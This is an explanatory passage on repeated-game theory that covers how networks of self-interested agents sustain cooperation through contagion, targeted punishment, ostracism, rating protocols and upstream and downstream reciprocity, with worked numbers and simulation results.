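For two agents this is the usual threshold. With b = 3 and c = 1, the threshold is 0.58 in a ring of three and 0.89 in a ring of ten, because punishment takes longer to get back to the cheater in a larger ring. Each agent only has to notice whether its own help arrived, and doesn't need to know who cheated or how large the ring is. But one accidental refusal ends all help in the ring.

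The condition is a limiting case of a result proved in *Networks of Relations* (Lippert and Spagnolo, 2004) for rings in which each agent wants to keep one neighbour's cooperation but has an incentive to cheat the other. Lippert and Spagnolo also show that the ring must be closed. If agent n can't help agent 1, then agent 1 receives nothing and has no reason to give. Agent 2 then receives nothing either, and cooperation unravels along the whole line. The same happens in trees and stars made of such links, whatever the value of δ and however well informed the agents are. Lippert and Spagnolo compare this to the way cooperation unravels from a known last round.

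They connect this result to the sociologist James Coleman's argument that parents have more influence over their children if they know the parents of their children's friends. When the parents know each other, the chain from parent to child to friend to friend's parent becomes a closed ring.

Lippert and Spagnolo find that the network adds nothing if every link can already sustain itself, because benefits in their model add up across links. Third parties help when a surplus incentive on one link can make up for a shortage on another, as with firms that meet in several markets. Giovanni Maggi applied similar reasoning in 1999 to trade agreements that countries must enforce themselves.

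### Why bad news may not travel

Agent 2 could also tell others what agent 1 did. If the news spreads faster than the refusals, agent n can stop helping sooner. But agents need a reason to pass the news on, and permanent punishment removes that reason. An agent that will never be helped again gains nothing by warning the others and continuing to give. It does better to stop giving at once, so the news spreads no faster than the refusals.

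Lippert and Spagnolo's remedy is a temporary punishment aimed only at the offender. The offender's neighbours withhold help for a set number of rounds, while the offender must keep cooperating. Everyone else carries on as before, and full cooperation resumes when the punishment ends. Because their own relationships will survive, the other agents have reason to report the offence and pass on the message. If the punishment lasts long enough, it can be as severe for the offender as permanent exclusion.

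The table shows the δ that a one-way ring needs to sustain cooperation when b = 3 and c = 1. In the third column, agents use targeted punishment, and news travels three links per round.

| Agents in the ring | Refusals spread by themselves | News travels three links a round | Everyone sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.33 |
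| 50 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.33 |

In the published version of this work, *Networks of relations and Word-of-Mouth Communication*, Lippert and Spagnolo (2011) conclude that contagion is a poor way to punish in such networks because it blocks information and so delays the punishment.

Another weakness of spreading refusals is that a good relationship between two members can undermine the larger arrangement. Suppose that in a ring of ten with δ = 0.9, agent 6 begins to help agent 5 in return for agent 5's help. These two now have an ordinary donation game and can cooperate without the others. If agent 1 cheats, the refusals reach agent 5, who is supposed to stop helping agent 6. But agent 5 would then lose agent 6's help, so it would rather continue. The refusals end there, agent 1 goes unpunished, and the rest of the ring has no reason to cooperate. Targeted punishment avoids this problem because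 agent 5 only has to pass on a message.

In *Internet peering as networks of relations* (2008), Lippert and Spagnolo apply the theory to internet service providers that agree to exchange traffic. They argue that two providers of unequal size can still maintain good connections if their agreements are part of a closed network. They also warn that payments between two providers may have negative effects, even if they benefit that pair.

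All this assumes that the messages are true. In the 2004 model, agents can keep a message to themselves but can't forge one.

### Contagion among strangers

Economists first studied contagion in populations whose members meet in random pairs and tell each other nothing. Michihiro Kandori in 1992 and Glenn Ellison in 1994 analysed how much cooperation such a population can sustain. Under a contagion strategy, a player who has seen a defection defects against everyone from then on. A cheat may never meet the victim again, but the victim defects against later partners, who then defect against theirs, and eventually the cheat can find nobody who cooperates.

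This rule is even less demanding than Tit-for-Tat because players don't need to recognise anyone. But as Xu and colleagues point out, a single error can end cooperation across the whole network. Larger groups tend to make their first error sooner. If each of 100 agents defects by mistake in one round out of 1,000, at least one of them does so in about 10 per cent of rounds, so the collapse begins after about ten rounds on average. A pair with the same error rate would go about 500 rounds before its first error.

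It is also hard to make every player willing to spread the punishment. A player who has just seen a defection may prefer to keep cooperating with neighbours who haven't heard of it yet. For fixed networks, *Efficiency in repeated games* (2014) constructs punishments that last a limited time and require only local information. When players discount the future, the main difficulty is giving each of them a reason to follow the rule after every possible history. One complication is that a player may expect the next defections to come from a particular direction.

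Forgiveness would make contagion less destructive, but the agents would have to agree on when to forgive. On a network, some agents may still be spreading the punishment after others have stopped, and an agent that sees only its own neighbours can't tell which phase it is in. Xu and colleagues conclude, citing work by Ali and Miller and by Jackson and colleagues, that forgiving forms of contagion are effective only on very specific kinds of network.

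### Keeping the damage local

The favour networks of Jackson, Rodríguez and Tan include examples of such a network. Suppose neighbours each need a favour from one another in one round out of ten, with b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.8. By the earlier formula, the future of one relationship is worth 0.8 to each of them, which is less than the cost of a favour, 1. Nobody would do a favour to keep only one relationship, but they would do it to keep two, since two are worth 1.6.

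If Ann, Ben and Cat are all friends and Ann refuses Ben a favour, her friendship with Ben ends. Her friendship with Cat is worth less than a favour on its own, so she and Cat can no longer count on each other either. Ann would therefore lose two friendships worth 1.6 in total to save 1, so she does better to help Ben. If she refuses anyway, Ben and Cat's friendship also breaks down, though neither of them did anything wrong.

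The damage stays within the trio. If Ann belongs to a second trio, each of her friendships in it still has another to back it up. But in a ring of twenty people who are each friends with the next, one refusal would leave two people with a single friendship each, and all twenty friendships would end one after another. The "quilts" in the title of Jackson and colleagues' paper are networks stitched together from small, tightly connected groups. People in such groups can easily find out what happened, because a third member like Cat deals with both of the people who have fallen out.

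Ostracism punishes the offender and leaves other relationships intact. *Self Governance in Social Networks of Information Transmission* (Balmaceda and Escobar, 2012) models investors who decide whether to trust an agent with their money. If the agent cheats one of them, that investor and her direct contacts never deal with the agent again. The news goes no further because only victims complain.

Whether an investor is safe then depends on who knows whom. Suppose the agent deals with one investor at a time, gains 15 by cheating any of them, and values each investor's future business at 9. The agent will cheat an investor who has no contacts. If three investors all know one another, the agent loses the business of all three, worth 27, by cheating any of them, so it stays honest. But if the first and third investors know only the second, the agent can cheat the first and lose the business of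 the first two. The third investor then has no contact left, so the agent can cheat her as well. It gains almost 30 in total and loses business worth 27. As in the favour network, cooperation fails because the third link is missing.

Ostracism requires investors to believe their contacts' complaints. If a complaint is false, an honest agent loses the business of everyone the accuser knows, and those contacts give up profitable dealings with the agent.

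### A rating system step by step

Xu and colleagues' rating protocol replaces gossip with a record that all of an agent's neighbours can see. It depends on a tamper-proof device that each agent carries. Before sharing begins, the devices work out how much each agent should share with each neighbour. They do this without a central computer, by exchanging provisional amounts and signalling which agents are being asked for too much. They continue until the plan yields the highest total payoff that the threat of punishment can support.

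Each round then has four steps:

1. The device recommends an amount for each neighbour. The recommendation depends on the neighbour's rating and is never larger for a lower rating than for a higher one.
2. The agent decides how much to share. It is free to ignore the recommendation.
3. The device checks what the agent did. If the agent followed every recommendation, its rating rises by one step with a certain probability, unless it is already at the top. If not, its rating falls by one step with another probability.
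4. The device sends the new rating to the neighbours' devices.

Two ratings are enough. Suppose an agent with the low rating receives nothing but must still share as usual with its high-rated neighbours, and suppose ratings always change after one round. A cheat then spends one round giving without receiving, after which it regains its high rating. Tit-for-Tat punishes in the same way, but here every neighbour withholds at once. Following the plan pays if

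δ × (benefit from all neighbours) ≥ (cost of sharing with all neighbours).

This is the pooled condition from the discussion of plentiful information. Xu and colleagues prove that some rating protocol can sustain a plan if and only if every agent meets the condition.

The ratings also solve two problems that Tit-for-Tat leaves open. Even a patient agent is willing to punish a low-rated neighbour, because by withholding as recommended it avoids the burden of sharing and keeps its own high rating. Its other neighbours don't mistake it for a cheat, because their devices receive its rating even when it shares nothing.

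### How harshly to punish when records contain errors

If the device never makes a mistake, permanent punishment deters best. If it does, every agent will sooner or later get a low rating it didn't deserve, and with permanent punishment sharing would eventually stop everywhere. Xu and colleagues therefore let agents regain the high rating as quickly as possible and make the fall only as likely as deterrence requires. With two ratings, they set the probability that a recorded offence lowers the rating to

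cost / (δ × benefit).

An agent in the measurement example might gain 2 from its neighbours' information and lose 1 by sharing its own. With δ = 0.9, the formula then gives a probability of 0.56 that a recorded offence lowers the agent's rating. If the device wrongly records an offence in 10 per cent of rounds, an honest agent has the high rating 94 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent if every recorded offence lowered the rating. At δ = 0.5, the formula gives a probability of 1, so every recorded offence must lower the rating.

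However, the formula is slightly too lenient. With perfect records, it makes an agent exactly indifferent between sharing and cheating, and errors weaken the threat because honest agents sometimes lose their rating and cheats sometimes keep theirs. If the device errs 10 per cent of the time in both directions, the probability in this example has to be about 0.67, and an honest agent then has the high rating 93 per cent of the time.

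Xu and colleagues tested the protocol on simulated scale-free networks, in which a few agents have very many neighbours and most have few. They measured the loss from self-interested behaviour by the price of anarchy, which is the best possible total payoff divided by the total that self-interested agents achieve, so a value of 1 means no loss.

| Error rate of the records | Price of anarchy across seven kinds of scale-free network |
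|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 to 1.03 |
| 5% | 1.01 to 1.04 |
| 10% | 1.02 to 1.05 |

Even the worst of these networks achieved about 95 per cent of the best possible payoff. The figures for simulations with errors may be a little too high if the simulated agents faced the lenient punishment probability just described.

### What a hub will not give

Even by pooling their punishment, neighbours can't make an agent give more than they are all together worth to it. The hub in the star of four agents therefore refuses the efficient plan, under which it would give up 3 for a benefit of 2.

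When δ is close to 1, under the best plan the hub will accept, it sends 0.75 units to each neighbour instead of 1, and each neighbour sends back 0.43 units instead of 0.33. The hub then gives up 2.25 for a benefit of 2.25 and only breaks even, while the other three gain about 1.29 each. Xu and colleagues report a price of anarchy of 1.036, so making the plan acceptable to the hub reduces the group's total payoff by less than 4 per cent. The loss is larger when players are less patient. With the same payoffs, the price of anarchy is about 1.13 at δ = 0.7 and 1.28 at δ = 0.5.

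A larger star does far worse. In this example, no amount of information can reduce the hub's error by more than 4, so the hub will never spend more than 4 a round, however many agents depend on it. With fifty neighbours, the efficient plan would have it spend 50. These are the best totals for very patient agents:

| Neighbours of the hub | Best possible total payoff | Best total the hub will accept | Price of anarchy |
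|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 3.86 | 1.04 |
| 10 | 11 | 6.43 | 1.71 |
| 50 | 51 | 8.33 | 6.12 |

In Xu and colleagues' simulations of star networks, which use noisier measurements, the loss also grows with the size of the star. Scale-free networks have hubs too but lose much less, probably because most of their agents can get information from someone other than the hub. Where agents can get it only from the hub, better punishment won't help, because the hub already prefers losing all its neighbours to serving them fully. The neighbours would have to offer it something else it values, such as payment.

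### False reports and fresh identities

The rating protocol depends on the devices to report ratings accurately. An agent that could reprogram its device would have it send out the top rating every round, and would then share nothing. Each device must also have an accurate measure of how much its agent gains from information. An agent that could understate its gains would look like the hub of a star and get a plan that required it to share less.

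Neighbours could report on one another instead, but the two-rating protocol would give them a reason to lie. When an agent's rating falls, its neighbours need not share with it for a round, while it must keep sharing with them. Each neighbour therefore gains from an accusation whether or not it is true. The protocol could require two accusers before lowering a rating, but then an agent could safely cheat one neighbour at a time.

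A cheat may also discard a bad rating by leaving and coming back under a new name. This makes punishment useless if newcomers start with a high rating. If they start with the low rating, the cheat gains nothing from a new name, but honest newcomers have to spend their first round giving without receiving, and so lose 2 in the measurement example.

Xu and colleagues treat newcomers more strictly. A new agent isn't part of the plan until the devices next recompute it, so until then nobody has a reason to share with the newcomer, and it has no reason to share with them. In each round, the devices recompute the plan with a fixed probability ρ and reset everyone's ratings at the same time. Frequent updates bring newcomers in sooner but weaken the threat of punishment, because a cheat's record may be wiped before it is punished. The agents therefore behave as though their discount factor were (1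 − ρ)δ.

A simulated network began with 50 agents and gained a new one about every ten rounds. With δ = 0.4, the price of anarchy was lowest, at 1.18, when the update probability was around 0.04, or once in 25 rounds. It rose to 1.35 when updates came once in 200 rounds and to 1.41 when they came about once in seven. These losses are much larger than those on the fixed scale-free networks, though part of the difference must come from the much lower δ.

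### Passing help on and rewarding a good name

Agents on the one-way ring help a neighbour because someone else has helped them. Biologists call this upstream reciprocity, and Pal and colleagues call it generalized reciprocity. Rating systems rely on indirect reciprocity, also called downstream reciprocity. Passing help on works on the ring because a refusal can travel in only one direction and must come back to whoever started it. In a population where anyone may meet anyone, most refusals fall on people other than the one who started them.

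Pal and colleagues' equations show that upstream reciprocity can in principle support full cooperation under the same condition as direct reciprocity, δ > c/b, but that it is more fragile. With 50 players, b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9, upstream reciprocators can safely forgive less than 4 per cent of defections, compared with 63 per cent for direct reciprocators. If upstream reciprocators forgive more, each player does better by defecting, because a defection harms the defector so little.

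In simulations where players could use only upstream reciprocity, the population mostly defected even when games were very long. Upstream reciprocity also undermined cooperation when players could choose between types of reciprocity and new strategies were rare. In a population that cooperated through direct reciprocity, upstream reciprocators, who passed help on, did equally well and could take over by chance, and defectors then exploited them. When players tried new strategies more often, though not too often, direct reciprocity resisted this takeover and cooperation was stable.

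Dubey and Chakraborty (2026), in *Upstream reciprocity versus downstream reciprocity*, put both types on networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours. They set b at ten times c and had each pair of neighbours meet about once per generation, so that direct reciprocity could have little effect. When the population contained only upstream reciprocators and defectors, there was almost no cooperation except in small or sparse networks. Adding downstream reciprocators raised cooperation under all three schemes they tried for replacing old players with new ones.

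When everyone began each generation with a clean record, downstream reciprocators helped upstream reciprocators spread by rewarding those who passed help on and shutting out defectors. When surviving players kept their records, downstream reciprocators drove upstream reciprocators out of most networks. An upstream reciprocator who meets a defector refuses to help the next person, which gives it a lasting bad reputation. Downstream reciprocators then treat it as a defector, because its record includes the refusal but not the reason. Players can therefore mistake punishers for cheats even when reputations are public, as they do when records are private.

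Under more sophisticated norms, refusing to help someone with a bad reputation doesn't count as an offence. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends such norms to groups whose members can't punish one person without hurting the rest. In its model, three players meet at random, and each pays either 1 or nothing into a common pool. The pool grows by a factor R, and the three share it equally.

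The researchers searched for combinations of norm and strategy that no rival strategy can invade, allowing for occasional mistakes. They found 656 cooperative combinations at R = 2, but only 128 remained at R = 1.1, where cooperation creates very little extra value. In all 128, players contribute when both of the others have good reputations, and a player in good standing withholds when exactly one of them has a bad reputation. Withholding in that case doesn't damage the player's own reputation. Members can therefore punish a cheat by withholding from the whole group without looking like cheats themselves, which members who simply copy one another can't do.

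Because the rule is strict, bad reputations can be hard to escape. In 12 of the 128 combinations, the population has a tipping point. If enough players start with good reputations, most players keep cooperating despite occasional errors. Otherwise, the population settles into a state where nearly everyone has a bad reputation and hardly anyone contributes.
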